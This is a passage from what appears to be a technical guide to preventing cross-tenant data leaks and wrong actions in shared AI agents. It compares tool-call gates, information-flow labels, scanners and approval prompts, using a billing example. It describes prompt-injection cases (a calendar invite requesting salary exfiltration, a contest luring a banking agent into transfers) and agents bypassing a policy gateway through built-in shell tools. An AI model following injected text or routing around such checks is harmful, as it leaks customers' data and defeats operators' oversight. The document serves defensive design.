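| Proposed refund | Owner in the billing database | Decision |
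|---|---|---|
| $600 on invoice 4502, 10 days old | Acorn | Allow, correctly |
| $1,950 on invoice 7310, to the law firm | Birch | Deny, because the owner is not the working tenant |
| $1,800 on invoice 4471, to the dental practice, 60 days old | Acorn | Allow, wrongly |

The $1,800 refund is wrong because the model applied Birch's 90-day refund period instead of Acorn's 30 days. The gate allows it because every fact it checks is correct. The employee may issue refunds, Acorn owns the invoice, and the practice paid $1,800. If a manager had decided to make the same refund as a goodwill gesture, the request would be identical.

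A rule based on Acorn's own refund period would catch this error, but not a wrong discount or delivery charge. A simpler tool may work better than more rules. If the refund tool accepts only an invoice number and the refund service calculates the amount from Acorn's terms, the model can't enter a wrong amount. This is the same fix as removing the tenant argument. It doesn't suit tools such as email, where the model has to write the content.

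No gate can catch the opposite mistake, in which the model refuses a refund that Acorn owes, because the model then makes no call.

### Where the gate can sit

An operator can check each tool call beside the model, in the tool adapter (the code that turns a model's request into a call to a specific service), at a gateway that all calls pass through, or in the target service.

Surapani and colleagues compare these positions with a worked example. A user asks a calendar agent to summarise the week's meetings. One invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The agent reads the calendar, proposes to look up the salary in the personnel system, and then proposes to email it.

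In the full design, software denies both proposals because the agent has permission only to read the calendar for this task, and a provenance label marks the invitation as untrusted. Neither denial depends on anyone recognising the sentence as an attack. With a gate in only one position, the email is harder to judge.

| Position | Information it has about the email | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Beside the model | Tool name and arguments | Can't connect the email to the invitation unless other software supplies the history; a helper agent can call the email tool by another route |
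| Tool adapter | The exact recipient | Can ban outside recipients, but can't distinguish this email from one the user wanted |
| Gateway | A valid token and an outside recipient | Has to refuse all outside email or allow this one, unless the token carries the limits of the task |
| Target service | The credential and the operation | Often can't identify the person behind the agent |

A guard in the orchestrator, which has the history of the whole task, could block the email because its content traces back to an untrusted invitation. Surapani and colleagues add that only a check in the target service can stop a call that bypasses the orchestrator. But that check needs information about the task, because an email service that receives only a valid credential has no reason to refuse to send the message.

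The calendar example is a thought experiment, so it gives no failure rates. Its main lesson is that a check placed closer to the model has more context but less power to enforce a decision than one placed closer to the target.

The target service is better placed to check Acorn's refund than it was to check the call in the calendar example. The check depends on who owns the invoice, which the refund service can look up in its own database. The service also receives every refund request, including those from scripts that skip the orchestrator. It lacks only the working tenant's identity, which the orchestrator can send in a signed credential. The refund service should therefore enforce the ownership rule, while the orchestrator can check whether a task such as "summarise my invoices" should lead to a refund.

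An operator that pays refunds through an outside company can't add rules to that company's software, so it has to check ownership in the tool adapter and make sure no other program holds the payment credential.

### The Open Agent Passport

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a gate called the Open Agent Passport. Each agent has a signed "passport" that lists the operations it may perform and limits such as a maximum payment. Before each tool call, the agent framework pauses and sends the call to a policy engine. The engine checks that the passport is active and covers the operation, then applies the rules for that operation. The engine denies the call if it finds no rules, and the framework also denies it if it can't reach the engine. Each decision produces a signed log entry.

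Uchibeke's company tested the gate in a public contest with a $5,000 prize, in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into unauthorised transfers. On the easiest level, where the policy allowed almost any transfer, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. On the hardest level, none of 879 succeeded.

The policy on the hardest level listed no permitted operations and set a limit of $0, so blocking all transfers would have scored just as well. The contest shows that the engine kept enforcing its policy after people had persuaded the model, but not how well a working bank's policy would separate good payments from bad ones. Uchibeke doesn't report how often the engine wrongly refused payments.

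The median decision took 53 milliseconds, excluding the network trip between the agent and the policy service. The software could not yet refer a call to a person, although the specification includes that option. It also judged each call separately, so someone could stay under a payment limit by splitting a large transfer into small ones. Acorn's policy has the same weakness, since it would not refer any of ten $1,900 refunds on different invoices to a person.

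### aiAuthZ

The Passport identifies the agent but not the person behind each message. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) presents a gateway that also identifies the person. A user's software signs every message with a secret key, and every tool call must cite the latest verified message in the session. The gateway takes identity only from signatures, so a document gets no extra authority by claiming to speak for the account's owner. The gateway runs on a separate machine, and the agent has no credentials for changing the gateway's policy.

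Kodathala tested 15 models on eight attack scenarios adapted from a published collection of agent failures. The 14 models that completed all eight refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. With the gateway in place, no attack reached a tool. Kodathala acknowledges that this follows directly from a policy that denies the user the dangerous tools. The practical benefit is that the outcome no longer depends on which model the operator chooses.

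A test on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection, gives a better idea of how the gateway affects ordinary work. The agents completed 80% of ordinary tasks with the gateway, down from 100% without it, because a list of approved payees blocked a legitimate first payment to a new payee. The gateway also blocked all seven calls that the attacker's text had prompted, although no attack had fully succeeded without it either.

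Kodathala also compared the full design with a reduced version that checked arguments but not the sender of each message. The full design blocked all nine failures in the comparison, and the reduced version blocked four. Kodathala wrote the reduced version to resemble the Passport but did not run the Passport itself, so the comparison measures the value of verifying senders and does not rank the two products.

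Verifying senders would not protect Birch, because a genuine Acorn employee sent the refund request. Kodathala notes that signatures don't restrain injected text that acts with the current user's own authority. To restrain such text, the gateway relies on rules about arguments, which cover file paths, web addresses, recipients and the size of writes. None of these rules identifies the owner of an invoice, and neither does Uchibeke's sample refund policy. That policy checks the amount, the currency and a reason code, so it would allow the refund on Birch's invoice 7310 if the amount was within the limit.

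### Amazon's policy engine and its sample refund rule

In March 2026, Amazon Web Services announced that a tool-call check was generally available in thirteen regions on AgentCore, its platform for running agents (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*). A gateway intercepts each of the agent's tool requests and evaluates it against rules, using the user's identity and the tool's inputs (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*). Administrators write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language. The gateway blocks a call if no "permit" rule matches it or if any "forbid" rule does.

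The sample rule in AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* is meant to let only a user named John issue refunds. Even this short rule contains a mistake, because the stated limit is "$500 or less" but the code requires an amount below 500. The gate would therefore refuse a refund of exactly $500.

For a shared system, the larger problem is that the rule specifies a user, a refund tool and a gateway, but no invoice. If John works for Acorn, the rule lets him refund $400 on one of Birch's invoices.

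An administrator couldn't fix this by adding a tenant argument to the tool and comparing it with the tenant in John's token. The model fills in the tool's arguments, so a match would show only that the model had written "Acorn". According to AWS, the result of a Cedar policy depends on the user, action and resource it names, the tool's inputs and the token's contents. None of these reliably identifies the owner of invoice 7310. An operator can use the AgentCore policy to limit who may issue refunds and how large they may be, but the refund service still has to look up the invoice's owner.

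Reviewers should also check whether the policy is being enforced. AWS's *API GatewayPolicyEngineConfiguration* describes a log-only mode, in which the engine records which calls it would have denied but lets them run. This mode is useful for testing a new policy on real traffic, but if an administrator forgets to turn it off, the engine will correctly log wrong refunds as denials without stopping them.

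### Calls that go around the gate

AWS states that AgentCore enforces policies on tool traffic that passes through its gateway. An agent that can reach a service another way can avoid those policies. Kodathala observed this with two agent runtimes, the programs that run a model and its tools. When the runtimes' built-in shell, file and web tools stayed enabled alongside the gateway, the model used them for the sensitive action, and the gateway never received a request.

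Kodathala offers three countermeasures. A checking program can reject any configuration that leaves overlapping tools switched on. The operator can place the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. Most effectively, the gateway can hold all the passwords and keys and use them only after approving a call. The agent then can't bypass the gateway to issue a refund, for example, because it doesn't have the payment credential.

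The credential behind the gate should also grant only narrow access. Surapani and colleagues examined Amazon Bedrock Agents, another AWS service, where an agent runs under a service role. The services it calls can trace a request to that role but not to the person who made it. If the billing agent's role covers both Acorn and Birch, a bug in the gate or a call that bypasses it exposes both firms' data.

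A safer gate would issue a credential for one refund. The credential would name Acorn, invoice 4471 and the amount, and would expire after one use or about a minute. If a later bug substituted Birch's invoice number, the refund service would reject the request because the number would not match the credential.

### Changes between the check and the action

A correct decision can be out of date by the time the refund service acts on it. Suppose the connection drops while the agent is waiting for a reply, and the agent sends the refund request again. Both requests reach the gate before either refund appears in the database, so both pass the balance check and the dental practice receives two refunds, $3,600 in total.

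Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. *Mind the Gap* (2025) studies it in agents and proposes three defences: rewriting the user's prompt, watching for risky pairs of tool calls, and combining such a pair into one tool so that nothing can change in between. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the three defences together reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8% on a benchmark of 66 tasks.

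A refund service can check the balance and record the refund in a single database transaction, so a repeated request fails because nothing is left to refund. If an outside company makes the payment, the service can attach a unique number to each refund, and the company can reject any request whose number it has already processed.

Asking a person for approval lengthens the delay before a call runs. While a request waits for a manager, someone else may refund the invoice, the employee may lose access, or the agent may change the amount. The gate should keep the exact call the manager read, run the policy again after approval, and refuse the call if anything has changed. Checking that the token is still valid isn't enough because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, a token can outlast the task it was for.

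### How carefully people read approval prompts

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so this figure alone doesn't show that people are careless.

In an experiment described in the same article, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused it early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more prompts.

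Anthropic published these results to promote an automatic alternative to approval prompts. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment, so an administrator responsible for real money might be more careful. Still, other studies found similar problems. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond the user's request. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 people supervised an agent for a simulated day and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far.

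*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files. Weak review by users contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had switched to automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files.

More informative prompts help somewhat. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to make 12 decisions each, half of them about unsafe requests, using one of four screens.

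| Information on the screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original restriction and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The further gain from rearranging those facts may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the difference runs from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. The sessions were short and half the requests were unsafe, so a manager who sees one bad refund in a thousand may well do worse.

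If the prompt reads only "Refund $1,800 to the dental practice?", a manager at Acorn has no reason to object. It would help to add that the invoice is 60 days old and Acorn's limit is 30, but software that can display both numbers can also compare them, without the mistakes a tired manager might make. The policy should deny late refunds by default and refer only requested exceptions, such as goodwill refunds, to a manager. It should never send a refund on Birch's invoice to anyone at Acorn for approval.

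Approval screens can themselves leak data on a shared system. Surapani and colleagues recommend showing the sources that influenced a request. This is sensible within one company, but in the Acorn case the screen would show Birch's invoice to the employee. The gate has to check who owns each source before displaying it.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), some products, including ChatGPT Actions, tie approval to the tool rather than the literal command. If such a product also saves the approval, a manager who approves one refund may have approved all later ones.

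Anthropic's alternative is to have a second model review each action. In the experiment with paid testers, the reviewing model blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In an earlier test, which Anthropic describes in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with it where the stakes are high.

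The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the results of those calls, so text injected into a result can't influence it. This also means it can't check where an identifier came from. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user wrote "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which might have been someone else's. Refunding invoice 7310 would be the same kind of mistake. A reviewer given only "refund the duplicate" and an invoice number can't determine whose invoice it is, but the refund service can look it up.

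## Following leaked data into replies, messages and memory

A refund request names an invoice, so the refund service can look up the owner. An email gives software much less to check. In Acorn's email to the dental practice, the sender and recipient are legitimate, and the leak is an ordinary English sentence about the law firm's price. To stop the email, software must either track where the sentence came from or detect Birch's data in it.

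### Labels that travel with the data

*Information-flow control* attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. A *provenance label* records where an item came from, which on a shared system mainly means who owns it. The method has three rules:

1. Label each item with its owner when it enters the system.
2. Give anything derived from several items the labels of all of them.
3. Release an output only if the recipient may see the data behind every label.

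FLOWSEAL, a design in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people who may receive it. A summary of two records then needs authorisation for both.

A label that names only the owner is too coarse for the Acorn email. Acorn owns all its customers' invoices, but the dental practice may see only its own. The label therefore also has to list permitted readers. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes labels that are sets of authorised readers. When two items are combined, only readers in both sets may see the result.

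| Step | Who may read the result |
|---|---|
| The search returns Acorn's invoice | Acorn's staff and the dental practice |
| The search also returns Birch's invoice | Birch's staff and the law firm |
| The model reads both | Nobody, because the two sets share no reader |
| The model drafts an email | Nobody, because the draft inherits the context's label |
| The agent tries to send it to the dental practice | The software refuses |

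The software would block even a draft that said only "we have refunded $1,800", because it cannot detect which parts of the context the model used. Paraphrasing doesn't get around the check either, since the label doesn't depend on the wording.

The same rule covers the agent's reply if the designer treats the user's screen as a recipient. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, checks each item against a policy before displaying it. A note saved to memory must also keep its label, so that Birch's details are still marked as Birch's when another employee's request loads the note a week later.

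### Labels on decisions

Labels can also catch the $1,800 refund that the gate wrongly allowed. The model had read Birch's refund period before it proposed the refund, so the request inherits Birch's label. A policy can then block any action on Acorn's account that carries another tenant's label. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) states the principle as "unsafe behavior can arise from influence, not content alone".

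Labels on replies also let the software catch a wrongly declined refund, even though the agent makes no tool call for a gate to check. The message declining the refund carries Birch's label, so the software withholds it and the employee learns that something went wrong.

*SPA* extends this to conditions and loops. Suppose an agent plans to email the dental practice only if Birch's invoice is unpaid. The email's text may be harmless, but sending it reveals something about Birch. *SPA* gives every action inside the condition the label of the data that the condition tests.

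### A wrong label stays wrong

A Birch invoice misfiled under Acorn enters the context with Acorn's label. Everything derived from it is then labelled as Acorn's data too, and the email goes out. The rules for combining labels work correctly throughout, so nothing later corrects the mistake.

An operator can reduce this risk by taking the label from the billing database instead of the search index. If the retrieval filter and the label check both read the index tag, one bad import defeats them both. Unlabelled items should have no permitted readers, so that a missing label blocks an output instead of releasing it.

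### One foreign document can stop all further work

If R₀ is the set of people who could receive the agent's output at the start and Aᵢ is the set of permitted readers of the i-th item it reads, then after n items the permitted recipients are:

Rₙ = R₀ ∩ A₁ ∩ A₂ ∩ … ∩ Aₙ

Reading more data can shrink this set but never enlarge it. *APPA* (2026), which combines a set of readers with a level of trust, calls the end result "collapse". In the Acorn case, one Birch chunk empties the set, so the agent can no longer send anything to anyone, including replies unrelated to Birch.

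Researchers call the gradual spread of restrictive labels *label creep*. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated it on thousands of random tasks. They marked some tool calls as sensitive and counted how many calls introduced a sensitive label or ran under one. Labels spread less when there were more agents, when the agents were linked directly, and when only a few agents had the sensitive tools, but no arrangement eliminated the spread. The simulation involved no language model and did not measure failed tasks, so it does not show how much work an operator would lose.

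Label creep should cause fewer problems in tenant isolation than in most other uses. An ordinary Acorn task reads only Acorn's data, so the tenant labels never conflict. A Birch label appears only after a fault, when stopping is the right response. The orchestrator can then discard the context and restart from the employee's request, using only items labelled as Acorn's. The employee loses some time and perhaps part of the conversation.

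Labels interfere more with legitimate work that combines data. The outside accountant's comparison of 40 clients would carry a label that lets only people entitled to see all 40 clients' data read it. Labels for individual customers cause the same problem within Acorn. An agent that has read ten customers' invoices can no longer email any of those customers, so each email needs a fresh context that contains only one customer's records.

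### Keeping data out of the planning model's context

An agent can avoid much of this if the model that chooses the next step doesn't read the data. *From Agent Traces to Trust* describes how CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) separates the sequence of steps from the data that passes through them. An invoice can then supply a value for a step, but text inside it can't easily add a new step.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) compared CaMeL with its own system, ELBA, on 105 attacks from the Slack tasks in AgentDojo, the prompt injection benchmark. Both systems resisted every attack with every model tested, even with their policies switched off. The separation alone was enough to defeat these attacks, so the result provides little evidence of how well a label policy keeps Birch's data from the wrong reader.

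Microsoft's FIDES, built by Costa and colleagues, hides data only when reading it would change the context's label. It stores the data in a variable and shows the model the variable's name. The model can then call the email tool to send the variable's contents without reading them itself.

This suits a task such as forwarding an invoice, where the steps are the same whatever the invoice says. Finding a duplicate is harder because it requires comparing what the invoices say. For these tasks, FIDES passes the data to a second, quarantined model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format, such as a date or a yes or no. A policy can relax the label on these short answers. An operator shouldn't allow that between tenants, since even a yes or no about Birch's invoice is Birch's information.

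With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo. With policy enforcement on, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. With enforcement off, it completed 6.3% fewer. Hiding data therefore makes some tasks harder to complete, but it helps more than it hurts when the agent's context would otherwise carry a label that blocks the next step. Both models are old, and the benchmark tests attacks, so these figures don't predict how tenant labels would affect task completion on a billing system.

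*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* criticises FIDES for leaving enforcement to the language model. This criticism conflicts with Costa and colleagues' own description of FIDES, in which a separate policy engine runs a deterministic check before any consequential action.

Another way to reduce label creep is to estimate which inputs influenced an output and drop the labels from the others. *Sightline* (2026) does this with statistical calibration. On an agent that used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, it removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of episodes. That may be a good trade for a company's internal documents, but it is a poor one between competitors, because a miss can remove Birch's label from text that contains Birch's data.

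Leaked data is hard to follow partly because of how language models work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that a model processes its context as one stream of tokens that may combine several sources, so a designer has to decide which parts to label separately. It suggests "soft" labels that estimate how much of each source an output contains. A tenant policy would still need a cut-off, and any cut-off above zero permits some leakage.

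### Where each argument came from

Full labelling requires changes throughout an agent. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a narrower method that checks only the sensitive arguments of each tool, such as a payment's recipient. A policy author lists these arguments and marks each source of text as trusted or untrusted. Before a call runs, the software looks for the argument's value in those sources and rejects the call if the value appears only in untrusted text. For example, it accepts a payee named by the user but rejects one that appears only in a retrieved document.

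They tested the design on AgentDojo and on InjecAgent, another injection benchmark.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks without AgentCap | Successful attacks with AgentCap | Drop in ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% | 5.09% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% | 0% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% | 8.63% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% | 0% | 5.9 points |

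AgentDojo has 97 ordinary tasks, so the first two drops amount to about three and seven tasks. Each figure comes from a single run, and a difference of three tasks could easily be due to chance.

AgentCap would stop the agent from copying Birch's accounts department on an email, provided the policy covers the recipient argument and treats invoice notes as untrusted. It helps less with the refund. The employee asked to refund "the duplicate invoice" without giving a number, so even the correct number appears only in the search results. Treating those results as untrusted blocks the legitimate refund, but trusting the invoice-number field also lets Birch's number through. The check would need each result's tenant, which the refund service can already look up.

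Some of the attacks that still succeeded against GPT-4o only needed the agent to write a particular text. AgentCap checks tool calls, so it can't stop the agent from putting Birch's price in a reply. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao also leave the tracking of data through long-term memory to future work.

### Rules on sequences of calls

Two tool calls can each be harmless alone but do harm together. *ToolGuardian* (Ravindran and Deochake, 2026) sets rules for such combinations. In one of its cases, an agent queries a database and then updates a project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. ToolGuardian blocks this sequence because it would send database records to an outside service.

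ToolGuardian judged all 20 test scenarios correctly, including eight with several steps. A version without the rules on combinations wrongly allowed four of those eight. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that they designed the scenarios alongside the rules, so the perfect score shows that the software follows its rules but not that the rules would cover a real company's work.

Sequence rules are of limited use for a billing agent. Its normal job is to search invoices and then email a customer, so a rule against sending email after reading private data would stop it from working. The sequence is also the same whether the search returns Acorn's invoice or Birch's. A useful rule would have to refer to the labels, for example by forbidding outside email after any result that belongs to another tenant.

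### Redaction and scanning

Simpler controls scan the text itself. Baig and colleagues redact personal data in the one function that prepares all tool results, so a new tool is covered even if its author forgets about redaction. Because the function runs before the model reads the result, redacted data can't reach a reply, a note or a decision. They provide no setting to disable redaction because they expect that somebody would eventually leave it disabled.

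The function masks data based on the name of the database column. This masks too much, such as a hotel's public switchboard number in a column called "phone". It also misses personal data in unexpected columns, such as a telephone number typed into a free-text note. Guests' names stay visible because front-desk staff need them. The same design in the billing system would hide the law firm's email address but not its name, its price or the note to Birch's staff.

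An operator can also scan outgoing text for other tenants' identifiers, such as Birch's invoice numbers and customer names. This takes little compute and catches exact copies, but it misses "a law firm across town got the same six chairs for less", which contains no identifier but may be enough for someone who knows the local market to identify the firm.

*When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (Ogundoyin and Ikram, 2026) measured how much such detection misses. The software it tested first searched for patterns and named entities, then used a language model to look for sensitive meaning. The table gives the share of sensitive values that the pattern and entity search found in development tests, and the share that still reached an unauthorised recipient in the final tests of the full system.

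| Kind of data | Found by patterns and entity search | Still leaked with the full system |
|---|---|---|
| Names, addresses and amounts | 85.0% | 17.6% |
| Account numbers, dates of birth and other formatted values | 65.1% | 23.3% |
| Information sensitive because of its meaning, such as a legal strategy | 36.0% | 55.7% |

Detection also depended on where the data appeared. The software caught 85.3% of the formatted values in messages between agents, but only 40.5% of those in writes to memory and 39.2% of those in tool arguments. Scanning is therefore weakest in some of the places where a leak can spread furthest. Tuning can fix particular gaps. Adding a pattern for local telephone numbers raised their detection from 19.6% to 99.3%, but no similar pattern exists for paraphrased data.

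Using a model to find paraphrases helps, but it creates borderline cases. When Ogundoyin and Ikram's software rewrote "pending harassment lawsuit" as "pending legal matter", the judging model still scored the text as a disclosure. The judge also mistakenly approved some rewrites that contained the protected value word for word, until the team added an exact comparison.

A scanner for tenant data can itself leak data. It needs a list of every tenant's customers, which is a valuable target for attackers, and users can learn what is on the list from what the scanner blocks. An Acorn employee could ask the agent to write sentences about various law firms and note which ones are blocked. FLOWSEAL returns only "safe" or "blocked", but either result still tells the user whether a guess was right. An operator could limit repeated attempts and alert its security staff instead of telling the user why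 the text failed.

### Limits on recipients and content

A fixed list of recipients stops the agent from writing to an address it found in Birch's note. It doesn't stop the email to the dental practice, because the practice belongs on Acorn's list. As with approved payees, a strict list also blocks the first message to every new customer.

Restricting the content works better for routine messages. The email tool could accept only an invoice number and a message type, and ordinary software would then fill a template with the customer's name and the amount from Acorn's records. The model would have no free text in which to mention the law firm. This suits confirmations and reminders but not replies to unusual complaints, which a person at Acorn could write.

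### Limits on memory

Separate memory stores for each tenant keep Acorn's searches out of Birch's notes. They don't help with the note about the chairs, because an Acorn session wrote it and the software correctly filed it under Acorn. The operator has to check what goes into a note as well as where the note is stored. With provenance labels, the memory store can reject anything that carries a second tenant's label.

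Without labels, the agent can save a few fixed fields, such as the invoice number, the action and the date, instead of prose. The store can check that Acorn owns the invoice before saving the record. Fixed fields leave out some useful context, such as why a customer was upset.

Expiry limits how long a leak lasts. If notes expire after 30 days, the one about the law firm is still there when another Acorn employee asks about chairs a week later. Expiring notes after a day would remove it in time, but would also erase most of the agent's memory. Expiry also fails if the agent copies an old note into a new one, because the copy starts with a new date. A derived note should therefore keep the earliest expiry date among its sources, as well as all their labels.

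### Data that passes between agents

Dividing work among several agents gives data more places to go. Ogundoyin and Ikram ran 485 scenarios from the AgentLeak benchmark with different numbers and arrangements of agents. The share of scenarios with any leak stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%, but the recipients changed. With seven agents in a hierarchy and no attacker, private data reached an agent added by that arrangement in 49.9% of scenarios. This rate depends on the test's assumption that all the added agents are unauthorised.

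The rates also varied widely with the model and agent framework, so an operator can't apply a leakage rate measured on one system to another. Across the larger arrangements, GPT-5-mini passed data to an added agent in 57.1% to 65.8% of scenarios, and Gemini-3.7-Flash in 9.3% to 11.5%. In a separate test that kept the model and prompts the same, 43.38% of the checked events leaked under AutoGen, a framework for running several agents, but only 0.29% under Google's ADK.

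When an agent asked another to confirm or restate a specific value, the reply disclosed protected data 25.9% of the time, compared with at most 2.7% for other kinds of message. In the billing system, a helper agent may prompt such a disclosure by asking "Was the price $300 a chair?", even though the question looks like careful work.

Ogundoyin and Ikram's remedy, RECONS, checks whether the particular recipient is allowed to have each value it detects. If not, it encrypts the value, replaces it with a pseudonym, rewrites the sentence, or deletes the value.

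| Method | Unauthorised disclosures that remained | Authorised disclosures that survived |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio, a standard redaction tool | 35.5% | 34.7% |
| Redact every detected value | 28.3% | 20.5% |
| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

RECONS leaked about as much as full redaction but preserved far more legitimate communication. This advantage may have little to do with checking the recipient, because a version that used the same fixed list of permitted fields for every recipient let through 29.81% of unauthorised disclosures and preserved all the authorised ones. The comparison is also based on little data, since only 10 of the 405 test scenarios contained anything an agent was allowed to share.

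Detection was the main limit, because in 95.5% of the remaining disclosures the software had never flagged the value and so never applied the rule about recipients. RECONS could identify a recipient only for messages between agents and reads from shared memory, so it fell back on the fixed list for tool arguments, logs and the final reply.

If every message between agents carries the provenance labels of its sender's context, a helper working for Acorn can refuse anything with Birch's label, however it is worded, without having to detect the leak. This works only if every agent and framework in the chain preserves the labels.

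Label creep also depends on how the agents are connected. In Gregory and colleagues' simulation, an agent that relays a message also picks up its label, so central coordinators accumulate restrictions that direct links would avoid. But the number of direct links grows quickly, from 10 among five agents to 190 among 20, and each is another channel to monitor. On a shared system, a simpler precaution is to start a fresh copy of each helper for every tenant's task. Otherwise, a helper that writes emails for both firms and keeps its history can carry Birch's price into Acorn's next message, even if the firms' main agents never communicate.

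## Choosing between retrieval filters and action checks

Few operators can build every control equally well. For most shared agents, the retrieval filter should come first, because once another tenant's data is in the context, no later control reliably keeps it out of the reply. An agent that moves money or changes records also needs an ownership check in the service that carries out the action. Some researchers would order the work differently, mainly because they worry about different harms.

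### Four places to put the effort

Arceo and Narsing argue for isolating data before the orchestrator builds the context. A retrieval filter removes the cause of the harm instead of dealing with each effect, and it works even if the model misbehaves. A denied query can also fail before the model runs, so the system doesn't have to generate an answer.

But the model can still take a wrong action when its context contains only the tenant's own data. Suppose the dental practice adds a line to its own order that reads "refund all our earlier invoices too". The order is Acorn's data, so the filter correctly returns it, but the model may obey the added line. Arceo and Narsing's architecture therefore also checks on the server whether tool calls are authorised.

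Surapani and colleagues, Kodathala, and Uchibeke start from that weakness and favor putting the effort into the action check. Anyone who can send Acorn an email or an order can add text to its agent's context, so the context can never be fully trusted. A fixed policy on the action applies regardless of what that text led the model to do. Uchibeke cites tests of PCAS, another policy engine for agents, in which policy compliance rose from 48% to 93% across leading models.

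An action check doesn't stop a reply that discloses Birch's price. Uchibeke compared the Open Agent Passport with ten agent risks listed by OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance. By his own count, the Passport fully covers one risk, partly covers seven and doesn't cover the other two, which are improper handling of output and poisoned knowledge. Both of these risks concern content, as does a leak between tenants.

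Baig and colleagues would enforce isolation in the database. They assume an attacker who fully controls which tools the agent calls and with what arguments, and they require isolation to hold anyway. A database rule can meet that standard. It also makes the choice between filters and checks less clear-cut, because it can restrict both reads and writes.

However, the rule covers only rows in that database, so it can't protect a mailbox, a payment company or a cache of finished answers. It also needs a scope narrower than everything the outside accountant is allowed to see, so that Birch's invoices stay out of the accountant's work for Acorn. A team that can't easily change its production database has to settle for a filter in the application, as Baig and colleagues did.

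The remaining option is to rely on the model to behave well, and to use a second model or a scanner to detect its mistakes. Uchibeke argues against depending on the model's behaviour, but says leading developers treat training a model to behave well as their main investment in safety. The advantage of this option is that it can help where nobody has written a rule. For example, a model that notices Birch's letterhead on an invoice retrieved for Acorn could ignore the invoice and tell the user. Models do stop some harm in practice. On the easiest level of Uchibeke's contest, the model declined to request a transfer in 202 of 788 attempts, so the policy engine had no request to check.

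Most of the other attempts on that level succeeded. Baig and colleagues object that a detector's rare misses add up at high volume, and that an instruction to the model has to compete with the attacker's text. That competition matters less in an accidental leak, because a stray invoice doesn't contain text written to persuade the model. However, the model often can't reliably tell who owns a document that looks like an ordinary search result. The model's good behaviour is useful as a last defence for replies, but it can't replace a filter.

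### How filters and checks differ in use

| | Retrieval filter | Action check |
|---|---|---|
| Harms stopped | All harms that begin with another tenant's search result | Wrong actions that show up in the facts it compares |
| If it wrongly lets something through | The model reads another tenant's data, usually without an error | Harm follows only if the model also proposes a wrong call |
| If it stops working and fails closed | The agent finds no documents | The agent can't act, but may still answer questions |
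| Added delay in published tests | About 19 ms per search | About 53 ms per call, plus the network trip |
| Upkeep | Correct owners and current permissions for every document | Rules for each kind of action |
| False refusals | Missing documents, which users may not notice | Blocked actions, which users usually notice |
| Audit | Easy to review as code, hard to check from search logs | A record of each decision, but only for calls that pass through it |

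The delays come from different set-ups, so they don't show that filtering is faster. The Passport took 53 milliseconds: about 20 to look up the agent's permissions, 15 to evaluate the rules, 10 to sign the decision and 8 for web overhead. A version that ran on the agent's own machine took 174 milliseconds because it started a separate program for each check.

At these speeds, a task with eight searches and three tool calls would spend about 0.3 seconds on both controls (8 × 19 + 3 × 53 = 311 ms). An agent that waits several seconds for each model response would barely be slowed by this. The delay would be more noticeable with a small model on the operator's own hardware, which took about 450 milliseconds per answer in Arceo and Narsing's tests, but even then it is rarely a good reason to leave out either control.

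Upkeep takes more work. The basic tenant filter is one comparison, but someone has to keep millions of tags and permissions correct. Arceo and Narsing warn that policies become harder to manage as tenants, roles and types of resource multiply. For action checks, most of the work goes into the rules. Uchibeke has published 21 rule sets, typically with three to eight rules each, for activities such as refunds, file access and messaging. A billing agent needs only a few of these sets, but each new tool may need another.

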